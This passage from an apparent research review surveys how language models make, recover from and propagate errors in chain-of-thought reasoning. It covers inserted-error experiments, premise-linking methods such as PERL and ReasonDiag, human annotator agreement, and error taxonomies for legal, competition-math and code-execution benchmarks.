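- **Copying error:** a wrong version of a number that has already appeared correctly in the question or the working.
- **Calculation error:** a wrong result where the working first states it.
- **Propagated error:** a wrong result, repeated the next time the number appears.

Only GPT-4 took part in this comparison. The table shows how often it still reached the right answer.

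| Problem set | Copying error | Calculation error | Propagated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 99.3% | 77.7% | 32.5% |
| ASDiv | 97.4% | 74.3% | 52.7% |
| SVAMP | 97.7% | 76.5% | 54.5% |
| GSM8K | 95.0% | 78.6% | 26.4% |

A copying error should be the easiest to repair because the original number is still in the text. In one problem, a farm has 10 acres that each produce 5 tons of grapes. When researchers changed the 5 to 7 in the reasoning, GPT-4 still calculated 10 × 5 = 50. A calculation error should be harder to repair because the correct result is nowhere in the text, so the model has to work it out again. With a propagated error, the wrong number appears twice, and the repetition makes it look correct.

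GPT-4 sometimes corrected only part of the error. In another problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The altered working listed Samantha's amount as $123 in two places. GPT-4 used the $123 to calculate $173 for Daisy, but used the correct $125 for Samantha in the total, so it answered $398 instead of $400.

The three conditions also differ in ways other than the evidence in the text. GPT-4 could respond to a calculation error immediately, but after a propagated error it resumed only once the text had used the wrong number again. In the farm example, no calculation had yet used the 7. Word problems also contain only a few numbers, so the original number is easy to find. A copying error in a long, jumbled list could be much harder to repair.

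Inserted errors also cover only some of the mistakes that models make. Yee and colleagues examined 74 wrong solutions that GPT-4 produced by itself, and only seven contained a calculation error that the model then carried into later steps.

### False facts in long traces

Reasoning models have more room to recover. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disturbed the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Each model then continued its own trace eight times from each point. All nine models had already solved every problem in the set, which covered mathematics, science and logic.

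Some disturbances were misleading: a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, or the start of an unrelated line of thought. Others were noise, such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Two were meant to be harmless: a correct step by another model and a paraphrase of the reasoning so far.

Most models recovered almost every time, whatever the disturbance. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times that number. The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the conditions in the problem. Five wrong steps, each separated by a paragraph of the model's own reasoning, hardly affected the strongest models on logic problems. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 99.8% after one wrong step and 99.1% after five.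 The accuracy of the weakest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the trace. QwQ-32B reached the right answer in 97.1% of cases when it continued disturbed traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the smaller model continued QwQ-32B's disturbed traces, it reached the right answer in only 67.1% of cases.

The paraphrase caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the models expressing less doubt. Normally, about 15% of sentences in a trace question the earlier reasoning, but paraphrasing cut this to about 7%, and the models continued in the same confident style. This explanation is plausible, but changes in content may also have lowered accuracy, because a check by GPT-5.1 found that 7% of the mathematical paraphrases and 8% of the logical ones did not preserve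 the reasoning. Adding "Wait" raised recovery by about one percentage point or less after a false fact or a wrong step, but by up to 20.5 points after an unrelated line of thought.

Repairing a wrong premise lengthens the reasoning even when the answer stays the same. A false fact made the remaining reasoning 11% to 66% longer in eight of the nine models. In the ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the remaining reasoning became almost five times as long, but a harmless extra step had the same effect, so repair does not explain the increase.

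These results look far better than those of Liao and colleagues, whose altered openings resembled a nearly finished solution with a wrong result. After a single false sentence, the model still has all the correct premises it wrote earlier, which is closer to the case of GPT-4 after a copying error. The problems were also easy enough for all nine models to solve.

A language model wrote the inserted errors, so some may not have been errors. The paper's example of a wrong step, for the problem about the two-digit number, restates the problem's condition correctly. A late disturbance may also come after the trace already contains the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows that an answer stated in the trace can strongly affect the final answer of small models. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were right 95% and 98.7% of the time when corrupted reasoning ended with a correct answer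 line, but only 40% and 35.3% when correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer line.

### What a right answer after an uncorrected error means

If a model never corrects an error and still gives the right answer, the error may have been irrelevant, or the model may have been lucky. The model may also have remembered the answer, or worked something out without writing it down. Only these last two explanations give a reason to think the answer did not come from the written argument.

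When a wrong premise doesn't change the answer, the most common reason is probably that the answer doesn't depend on it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but ended in the right answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip too small to affect the conclusion. The argument for the answer failed in only two. One of those two questions asked, among other things, whether a property of a violin would go up or down with a mute on the bridge. The model chose correctly for the wrong reason, which can easily happen when there are only two options.

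Irrelevant errors and lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the correct answers in Yee and colleagues' experiments. The researchers had checked that their errors mattered, and the answers were numbers rather than multiple-choice options. When they raised one number by 1 in GSM8K solutions, Claude 3 Opus still reached the right answer 67.7% of the time. Only 2.7% of its responses showed any repair, even counting silent recalculation and simply stating the correct value. When they raised the number by 101, the model was right 89.7% of the time and showed a repair in 1.8% of responses.

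The remaining explanations are memory and unwritten computation. A remembered answer would be equally available after a small error and a large one, so the model must have responded to the implausible number in some way. It could still have detected the error and then used a remembered answer. GPT-4, by contrast, usually wrote out its corrections. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar range among more recent models given a faulty calculation. Some followed it, some called it a typo and recalculated, and a large Mistral model wrote that it would correct any mistakes but never identified the error.

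Arcuschin and colleagues looked for restoration errors, in which a model makes an error in its reasoning and then silently repairs it. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to select the responses with right answers, judge their steps individually and together, and then re-examine each suspicious step. This process flagged at most about 2% of correct answers. The researchers concluded that they had found no restoration errors except those likely due to contamination, meaning that the models had probably seen the questions in training.

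This negative result is consistent with the high recovery rates for inserted errors. One study measured how often correct answers contain a silent repair, and the other measured how often a model recovers once an error is present. A model that rarely makes mistakes on easy problems can have few silent repairs in its correct answers and still recover from most inserted errors.

Contamination is also not the only explanation for the cases they found. In one, Bernadette has a 16-minute drive and wants to arrive 5 minutes before Wayne, whose drive takes 4 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first wrote that Bernadette must leave 9 minutes before Wayne arrives. It then wrote 21 minutes without mentioning the change, and subtracted 4 to get the correct answer, 17. The model could have calculated the 21 from the problem, as 16 plus 5, rather than remembering it. The search may have missed other cases, because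 automatic judges tend to overlook errors when the answer is right. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of solutions with a wrong intermediate number, the same rates as for unaltered solutions.

Harder problems give better evidence that models don't just remember the right answers. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested models on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and looked for right answers that rested on clearly illogical steps. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, and then claimed that a "careful examination" had ruled out every larger n. Its answer, n = 1, is correct. Models also took such shortcuts on the 2024 exam, where people confirmed 14 of the 17 suspected cases.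 That exam took place after the models' training data ended, so they cannot have remembered the answers, but they may have guessed them correctly from a few examples.

### Correct steps and a wrong answer

A model can also get every step right and still state the wrong answer. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, gave models the truth table of a logical operator, sometimes under an invented name, and asked them to apply it repeatedly. Each result is a premise of the next step, as in ((A op B) op C) op D. When the operator had to be applied seven times, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors in 450 problems, and in all 31 every step was correct but the stated answer was wrong. In a second run, a program checked 34 errors and found the same pattern in each, with the last step coming to "true" and the model then answering "false".

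The correct value was easy to read from the text. In new conversations, Claude identified the result of the last step in all 31 chains and GPT-4o did so in 30. The model had therefore failed to give its own conclusion as the answer, much as Llama 3 8B miscopied the final state in the coin task. Claude made none of these errors in 300 problems when a prompt required it to look up and state every result separately.

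In Rao and colleagues' results, Claude did better with eight, nine and ten applications than with seven, which counts against their suggestion that the model falls back on "false" as uncertainty builds up over a long chain. GPT-4o and o3-mini made no errors with seven. The failure is also partly random, since only 46% of the 31 problems went wrong again when the researchers repeated them at the same setting.

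A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it as it continues reasoning. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model did this in 1% to 4% of cases. Many repairs begin with "wait", but a sentence that begins this way can also introduce a false premise. The paper tested this at 90 points where the model had the right answer, by inserting a sentence that began "Wait, I made an error earlier" and gave a wrong answer as the correction. When asked for an answer immediately afterwards, the model gave the wrong one in 64.4% of cases and kept the right one in 32.2%.

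## Tracing a wrong step back to its source

A reader who finds a wrong step in a chain still has to work out whether the mistake began there or earlier. Rereading is enough for a short chain, but not for a trace with hundreds of steps. Researchers have therefore used language models to reconstruct the links between steps, so that a reader or a program can trace an error back to its source.

### Premise-augmented chains

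Mukherjee and colleagues call a chain with these links a premise-augmented reasoning chain. Earlier research had found that irrelevant text makes models worse at word problems, so they expected a model to check a step better if it saw only that step's premises. Their method has three stages:

1. For each step, a language model reads the question and all earlier steps, then lists the ones that the step directly relies on. The question counts as step 0.
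2. The model checks each step for calculation errors without seeing anything else. It then checks the step's logic against the question and the listed premises, which the prompt tells it to assume are correct.
3. A program goes through the chain in order. If a step passed both checks but has a wrong premise, the program marks it as an accumulation error, the paper's term for a propagated error. Later steps that rely on this one then have a wrong premise too.

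Suppose a model solving the pens problem, where pens cost £0.50 each, misreads 14 boxes as 16 and later makes a division error.

| Step | What the model writes | Premises | Calculation | Logic | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 × 6 = 96 pens | question | right | wrong, the question gives 14 boxes | native error |
| 2 | 96 − 20 = 76 working pens | question, step 1 | right | right | accumulation error |
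| 3 | The faulty pens cost 20 × £0.50 = £10 | question | right | right | correct |
| 4 | So there are 76 pens to share out | step 2 | none | right | accumulation error |
| 5 | 76 ÷ 8 = 9.25 pens per class | question, step 2 | wrong, it is 9.5 | – | native error |
| 6 | Two classes together get 2 × 9.25 = 18.5 pens | step 5 | right | right | accumulation error |

The links from step 6 lead back to the bad division in step 5, then through step 2 to the misread number in step 1. Both mistakes need fixing, because correcting only the division would give each class 9.5 pens instead of the correct 8.

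The result depends on whether the model links each step to the right premises. If it fails to list step 1 as a premise of step 2, the 96 has no apparent source, and the logic check may report a new mistake in step 2. If it wrongly lists step 2 as a premise of step 3, perhaps because both use the 20 faulty pens, the program marks step 3 as an accumulation error even though it is correct. Mukherjee and colleagues consider missing premises the more serious problem because an extra premise does not stop anyone from verifying a step. That is true of the second stage, but in the third stage an extra premise can cause a false alarm.

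### How many premises the models find

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems from GSM8K (grade-school math), MATH (competition math), Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. They selected chains with right and wrong answers, then had GPT-4o insert errors in the correct ones and adjust the later steps to match. The resulting data set, PERL, has 607 chains, of which 203 are correct, 214 contain Llama's own errors and 190 contain inserted errors.

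OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels for premises and errors, so the scores below partly measure agreement with that model. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with the premise labels in four and the error labels in five. The disagreement rate for error labels was therefore 7%, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 15%.

The table gives each model's lowest and highest results across the four collections.

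| Model | Share of premises found | Share of listed premises that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5–97.6% | 69.8–81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.8–94.4% | 69.4–85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.6–95.4% | 72.6–84.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8–89.3% | 51.0–65.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.3–86.2% | 57.7–72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.7–72.6% | 55.5–67.4% |

The three strongest models found about 90% of the premises or more, but up to 30% of the premises they listed were extras. The chains were also fairly easy to map. They averaged 7.3 steps, and the longest path of links averaged 6.0, so most were close to a straight line.

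Mukherjee and colleagues also asked models about each pair of steps separately. On correct GSM8K chains, this raised the share of premises that GPT-4o found from 93.7% to 99.0%, but lowered the share of listed premises that were right from 89.4% to 75.3%. Models often listed indirect premises, which is like listing the cafeteria's original 23 apples as a premise of 3 + 6 = 9. The pairwise method also requires many queries, since a 30-step chain has 435 pairs.

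### How many errors they find

The next table shows how often two models labeled steps correctly in GSM8K chains with naturally occurring errors, both when they saw the full text and when they used the premises they had extracted themselves.

| Model | What it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Propagated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | full text | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | extracted premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
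| Llama 3.1 70B | full text | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | extracted premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |

Propagated errors show by far the largest gain, but the shorter text may not be the main reason. With the full text, the model had to recognise these errors itself, whereas in the new method a program finds them by following the links. The full-text prompt also told the model to "Focus ONLY on whether the current step is valid", which could lead it to accept 96 − 20 = 76, even though the same prompt defined accumulation errors. A fairer comparison would let the model check each step against the full text and then use the same program to mark propagated errors.

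The smaller gains on native errors are better evidence that seeing less text helps, because the model has to find those errors itself in both versions. However, the new method also used two separate checks instead of one, which may explain some of those gains.

The method also raises more false alarms. On MATH chains with the right answer, the share of steps that GPT-4o labelled correctly fell from 98.6% with the full text to 91.8% with extracted premises. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 90.6% to 51.0%.

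Planted errors were easier to find than natural ones. Using extracted premises, GPT-4o labelled 86.7% of the steps correctly in GSM8K chains with planted errors, but only 65.2% in those with natural errors. Tests that rely on planted errors may therefore make models look better at checking reasoning than they are.

### Three ways to count inherited errors

The simplest convention is to stop at the first mistake. Zhao and colleagues describe ProcessBench, a widely used set of mathematical solutions, as a test of whether models can find the earliest wrong step. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* uses the same convention for physics solutions. Its annotators marked the first false step and did not have to decide which step was most responsible for the final answer, a judgement the paper describes as less reliable.

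Mukherjee and colleagues label every affected step and put inherited errors in a separate category. Zhao and colleagues also label later steps, but they give an inherited error the same type as the original mistake and accept steps that only restate an earlier error. Their error types are for sound recordings, so the table applies their labeling rules to the pens chain using two types instead, copying and calculation.

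| Convention | Steps marked wrong | Copying errors | Calculation errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | 1 (steps 2–6 unlabelled) | 1 | 0 | – |
| Keep inherited errors separate | 5 of 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Pass on the original type | 4 of 6 | 2 | 2 | – |

The model made two mistakes, a copying error and a division error. Only the convention that puts inherited errors in a separate category gives that count directly. Stopping at the first error misses the division error. Labeling inherited errors with the type of the original mistake counts each mistake twice, because step 2 inherits the copying error and step 6 inherits the division error.

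When annotators give later errors the same type as the original error, step 5 is hard to label because it uses an inherited number and also miscalculates. The table counts it as a calculation error. An annotator who labeled it a copying error would probably label step 6 the same way. All four wrong steps would then be copying errors, and the count would omit the bad division.

Such losses could be common. PERL has 764 native errors and 404 chains that are naturally wrong or have planted errors. If nearly all the native errors are in those chains, each chain has almost two on average, and a benchmark that stopped at the first error in each would miss nearly half of them. Stopping early still makes sense for testing whether a model can find where an argument fails. It also spares annotators from judging steps that follow from a false number.

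The convention also affects the scores of error-finding models. On the sound benchmark, without worked examples in the prompt, Gemini 3 Flash scored 61.2 for identifying the first wrong step and 72.7 for identifying all wrong steps. Random guessing scored 2.6 and 44.2, respectively. Gemini's lower score is much further above chance than its higher one, so comparing the two directly would be misleading.

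### False alarms that spread

A wrong judgement about one step can spread through the links just as a wrong premise can. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that draws the links in a trace and highlights suspected errors. It extracts premises with a prompt adapted from Mukherjee and colleagues, checks factual claims by searching the web, and uses a logic solver to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

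The test set had 13 long traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, which people had labelled. On average, the tool found 80.1% of the wrong sentences in a trace, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found fewer errors (65.8%) but was right more often when it flagged one (43.2%).

ReasonDiag is strict by design. It reports a factual error if a web search finds no evidence or conflicting evidence. Reasoning that relies on even a small unstated assumption fails its logic check, whereas VeriCoT, Feng and colleagues' system, would try to supply the missing premise.

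In one trace, the model correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference between two triangular numbers (totals such as 1 + 2 + 3 = 6). For example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 − 6. The web search returned a related but different claim, which the tool treated as a refutation. This mistake led to 18 flagged steps in a row. Another run of flags in the same trace was 98 steps long.

Across the 13 traces, 44.48% of the false alarms were inherited in this way. The others came from misjudging individual steps, so handling the links better would solve only part of the problem. If the average precision of 30.6% also held for all the flags pooled, removing every inherited false alarm would raise it to only about 44%.

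Chen and colleagues argue that inherited false alarms are less of a burden than scattered ones, because a user can trace a whole run of them back to one step and check that step. This works only if the user can tell that the step is true, which takes some mathematics for the claim about triangular numbers. Sixteen people who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps, but the ratings do not measure how accurately these users located them.

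One participant used the links to follow a doubtful fact through a DeepSeek-R1 trace about baseball in 1977. The model first recalled a player's statistics with the words "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figures as established facts, without new evidence. A reader who checked only the nearest premise would have missed the original doubt.

### How many labels an analysis can use

After finding the step where an error began, a researcher still has to work out what kind of error it was. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) needed to classify the errors in thousands of failed attempts at physics problems. They had trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and wanted to know which errors the training had removed.

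Their early methods failed. When they gave a language model a whole trace of more than 10,000 tokens, it often attributed the error to mistakes in attempts that the physics model had already abandoned. Checking the trace line by line removed context that the analysing model needed, and many reasoning steps ran over several lines. Separate error categories for each problem captured the details but made the problems impossible to compare.

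In the final version, an analysing model first deletes repetition and abandoned attempts without rewriting anything, then divides what remains into 5 to 15 steps. It compares these with the steps of a correct solution and labels the errors. When the researchers offered many labels, models often swapped one for another between runs, and physicists who reviewed the results often found the alternatives equally valid. The team therefore settled on four labels: factual, mathematical, logical and executional, the last for mistakes in turning the result into computer code.

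The short list makes the labels more repeatable but hides where a premise came from. "Factual" covers misremembered physics, misread problems and contradictions of earlier results, so it combines recalled, borrowed and derived premises. On the 20 problems that improved most with reinforcement learning, major factual errors fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per failed attempt. That figure alone cannot show whether the model misremembered less physics or misread fewer problems.

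Even with only four labels, models can disagree about how to classify errors. Woodward and colleagues asked two models to analyse the same steps from 52 failed attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 10% of the errors it found as factual and 22% as executional, while the figures for gpt-oss-120B were 17% and 15%. Some errors can fit more than one label, such as the step from y = A/x to x = Ay, which could be a mathematical or a logical error. Woodward and colleagues regard the totals as more reliable than the labels for single problems. A comparison before and after training is safer if the same model labels both sets.

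Similarly, Mukherjee and colleagues used just two kinds of native error, mathematical errors and logical inconsistencies, but models confused them so often that the researchers merged the two for scoring. An overall figure such as the 86% agreement on grid puzzles is not enough to show that a finer scheme is repeatable, because most of that agreement comes from steps without errors.

### How well people locate errors

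Human annotators also agree more often on whether a solution contains an error than on where the error begins. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, six annotators independently marked 18 physics solutions by language models. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step. Counting answers one step apart as agreement raised the second figure to 64.3%.

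Most of the discussion of these disagreements was about exploratory reasoning. The researchers decided that trying an unsuitable approach and abandoning it is not an error, but that making a false claim along the way is. They also dropped the label for error type, because two of the categories accounted for 74.5% of the annotators' judgements.

In the main study, the researchers compared the physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two language models. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, against 15.1% expected by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing whether each label came from the physicists or the models. The author's decision determined the label for 16 of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a reasoning error.

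People did much better with planted errors in short chains. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 participants looked for errors in solutions that GPT-5 had written in six formats. The solutions averaged about four steps. Some contained one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

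| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| One of several chains, chosen by majority vote | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format was the plan followed by its execution, although participants located only 57.1% of the errors in it. Each percentage comes from at most 50 judgements, so small differences mean little. The formats also did not all contain the same errors, because the researchers planted errors in only two formats' solutions to the questions based on Wikipedia passages. The results combine wrong premises with wrong calculations, so they do not show which people find harder to locate.

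In a separate task, participants had to pick the step that introduced an important supporting fact, rule or check. They agreed poorly, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.05 and 0.48 depending on the format. The researchers who drew the links in ReasoningFlow reached 0.92, but they worked from detailed definitions and had helped to design the scheme. Ordinary readers may often notice an error in a chain without being able to identify the premises behind it.

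### Written premises and the model's computation

All these methods trace errors through the text, but the premises in the text may not be the ones that influenced the model. Lee and colleagues hid earlier steps from QwQ-32B and measured how its probabilities for later steps changed. These changes did not predict which steps were linked in the text significantly better than choosing the nearest steps did.

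Models may still use their written premises despite the mismatch, which could have other causes. Lee and colleagues point to earlier research in which distance between steps alone made such measurements noisy. A nearby step can also affect the wording of the next one without being a premise for it. If a model has repeated a premise, hiding the original may change little. In the pens chain, for example, the number 76 would still be visible in step 4 if step 2 were hidden. Even so, a link between two steps in the text is weak evidence that the model used one to produce the other.

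The gap can be wider in commercial products that show only a summary of the reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that ReasonDiag can also analyse summaries if they are long enough. The links then connect statements in the summary, which may leave out a premise that the model wrote.

The written links are still enough to correct the argument, because the school bought 14 boxes whatever happened inside the model. An experiment is needed to find out whether the misreading caused the wrong answer. A researcher could change step 1 to 14 × 6 = 84, delete everything after it and have the model continue several times. If the later steps then used 84 and the answers changed too, the number written in step 1 would have affected the answer.

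## Premise errors in law, mathematics, code and other benchmarks

Researchers have also classified reasoning errors in law, competition mathematics, programming and software design. What counts as a premise error in each field depends on what the problem provides. A legal exam question may include all the necessary rules, while the solver of a competition problem has to recall the theorems. A program specifies every operation, so most of the work is calculation.

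### Misread rules in legal questions

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* uses 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure, the rules that govern non-criminal lawsuits. The questions come from a study guide for law students and include the relevant legal rules. In one, Marla is attending a two-year course in Denver, and the model must decide where she is legally domiciled. Many models choose Montana because the course is short. The right answer is Colorado, because she lives there and has no definite plans to leave, which the law treats as an intent to stay indefinitely.

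The researchers count every step before the final one as a premise, even if the model inferred it. They distinguish three faults:

- **Misinterpretation:** the model misunderstands, leaves out or misapplies part of the question or the rules, or draws a wrong assumption from them.
- **Irrelevant premise:** the statement does not help to answer the question, though it may be true.
- **Factual hallucination:** the statement contradicts the facts of the case or has no basis in reality.

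Four students labelled 120 chains by hand, covering 30 questions and four models. A step can have more than one fault, and the counts do not always add up to the number of steps.

| Model | Steps | No error | Misinterpretation | Irrelevant premise | Factual hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 135 | 94 | 31 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 145 | 114 | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 109 | 77 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
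| GPT-4 Turbo | 148 | 120 | 25 | 2 | 0 |

Misinterpretation accounts for 115 of the 131 faults (88%), but this broad label covers both misreading a rule and reading it correctly but applying it badly. Only misreading the rule involves a wrong borrowed premise.

The researchers then had GPT-4o label all 875 chains from five models, including its own, with about 4,844 steps in total. At first, it often confused misinterpretations with irrelevant premises or factual hallucinations. A reader can in principle find a hallucination by checking the supplied text, but may need the expert's answer to see a misinterpretation. However, one often leads to the other within the same step. The researchers therefore wrote a separate check for each type of error, had GPT-4o explain its labels, and used another prompt to combine the results.

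On the hand-labelled chains, the final system found 84% to 91% of the faulty premises and accepted 86% to 94% of the sound ones. These figures depended heavily on the judge, GPT-4o. With the same prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash found about 78% of the faulty premises in Mistral's chains but accepted only about 21% of the sound ones.

### Right legal answers from false premises

The legal scheme also labels the final step by whether the answer is right and what it is based on. The table shows the hand labels. "Other" covers right answers from incomplete premises and right answers that misstate the chosen option. The counts for Mistral and GPT-4 Turbo each add up to 29, although both models answered 30 questions.

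| Model | Right, no error | Right, false premises | Wrong, false premises | Wrong, incomplete premises | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 2 | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | 2 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |

The scheme has no label for a wrong answer that a model reaches from true and sufficient premises. The researchers label these cases "incomplete premises", arguing that the model must have failed to state something important. The scheme therefore counts a pure failure of inference in the final step as a missing premise.

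Judging by GPT-4o's labels, right answers from false premises appear much more common than in the hand-labelled sample. Across all 175 questions, GPT-4 Turbo answered 72.5% correctly, but only 41.7% of its chains reached a right answer with no flagged error. More than two in five of its right answers came with a flagged premise, compared with one in 17 in the hand-labelled sample. GPT-4o itself answered 73.7% correctly, and 44.5% of its chains reached a right answer with no flagged error.

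False alarms probably explain part of this difference. On the hand-labelled questions, the automatic system found errors in four of the 16 GPT-4 Turbo conclusions that people had judged free of error. If it rejected a quarter of all flawless chains, that would explain nearly half the gap between 72.5% and 41.7%. The paper's example is also doubtful. GPT-4o flagged the premise that Marla's intent was "somewhat ambiguous", although the paper also describes her plans as ambiguous. The paper takes the gap as a sign that models rely on superficial patterns from training, but that conclusion needs a more reliable count.

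### Uncorrected false premises in competition mathematics

*Reasoning Jury* used its panel of language models to study errors on the 2026 AIME, a US mathematics competition with 30 problems. The researchers first collected traces from three open models: gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. A language model sorted the faults the panel found into 56 types in eight groups. The paper gives its detailed counts for a fourth open model, Nemotron 3 Super, which attempted each problem 64 times.

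The panel found 3,384 faults in Nemotron's 1,920 traces. The table lists the three most common types and some others that involve premises.

| Fault | Group | Count | Share of all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning on an uncorrected false premise | self-monitoring | 927 | 27.4% |
| Unfinished solution | output | 254 | 7.5% |
| False claim about a mathematical fact | logical reasoning | 218 | 6.4% |
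| Unproven assumption treated as fact | proof | 122 | 3.6% |
| Misuse of a computed or given value | computation | 99 | 2.9% |
| Misread or altered condition | problem interpretation | 36 | 1.1% |

Long reasoning from a false premise made up 82% of the faults in its group. The panel rated nearly all the affected steps "fatal", but gave unproven assumptions that rating much less often.

The panel's instructions reserve "fatal" for steps that would teach a model a false general rule, such as a wrong formula. A single miscalculation is rated "major". A fatal step does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer. Each later step that builds on an error gets the same rating as the original, so long reasoning from a false rule contains many fatal steps by definition. If a model states a false formula and uses it for 30 more steps, all 31 steps are fatal. An unproven assumption, by contrast, may well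 be true.

The largest category describes what the model did with a premise, but not where the premise came from. The model could have misread the problem, misremembered a theorem or miscalculated an earlier value. Sorting the 927 cases by source would require going back to the traces.

The paper also uses the assumption label loosely, since neither of its two examples is an assumed premise in the usual sense. Both come from one trace, about a problem that pairs each number in one set with a number in another. In the first, the model rules out swaps of two numbers, but not longer cycles, and concludes that only one pairing is possible. The conclusion is true but the proof has a gap, so this is an incomplete inference. In the second, the model states a rule that is too general and corrects it in the next step.

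Nemotron answered correctly in 80% of its attempts. Traces with correct answers averaged 0.99 faults, of which 0.17 were fatal, compared with 4.86 faults and 2.31 fatal ones in traces with wrong answers. Because correct answers were four times as common, their traces contained about 45% of all the faults.

These counts are provisional. The researchers tested how well such panels locate faulty steps on other benchmarks, but they did not check the descriptions or severity ratings against human judgements. They present the classification as a demonstration and warn that another run could produce different categories.

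### Calculation and recalled rules in code

In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict a program's output without running it. They tested 427 Python programs with 12 inputs each, including extreme and invalid ones. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini (labelled GPT-4o in the results tables). Accuracy ranged from about 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the type of input.

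People examined only the traces in which the model failed and sorted the failures into nine categories. The counts below are sums of the paper's results for valid inputs.

| Category | Traces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | works out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | runs through a loop that should never start |
| Misreported output | 116 | builds "aaayyyaba" but reports "aaayyyaab" |
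| Skipped statements | 113 | leaves out updates inside a loop |
| Lack of verification | 99 | treats 2639 as prime without checking |
| Misread input | 97 | gets the length of the input wrong |
| Control flow | 89 | treats two different characters as equal |
| Built-in functions | 55 | gives a wrong result for a standard Python function |
| Hallucination | 34 | makes up large numbers instead of calculating them |

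The program and its input supply the borrowed premises, but the model has to recall how Python works. Errors with built-in functions are the category closest to wrong recalled premises, though they account for only 3.9% of the failures. That figure is not a reliable estimate of how often models misremember Python, because the categories don't separate faulty recall from other mistakes. The loop in the table counts downwards from −11 towards 0, so it should stop at once. A model that runs it may have misremembered how such loops work, but the researchers classed this as an indexing error. They classed a model's claim that minus infinity plus infinity equals 0 as a computation error. One of their examples of a built-in function error involves MD5, a scrambling procedure that a model could remember perfectly and still fail to carry out by hand.

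Each failed trace has one overall label, so the classification does not count inherited errors. In the first example, the wrong 9 caused errors in several later numbers in a list, but the trace counts as one computation error.

Abdollahi and colleagues also tested whether correcting the calculation would repair the answer. For each of 439 computation failures, they worked out the right value with a short program and gave it to the model with the correct part of its reasoning. This fixed 58% of the failures. In the others, the model sometimes did not use the value, made a new mistake or went wrong because of another flaw. They did not rerun the models without the correct value, so some of the 58% might have succeeded anyway.

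### Right premises and a false conclusion

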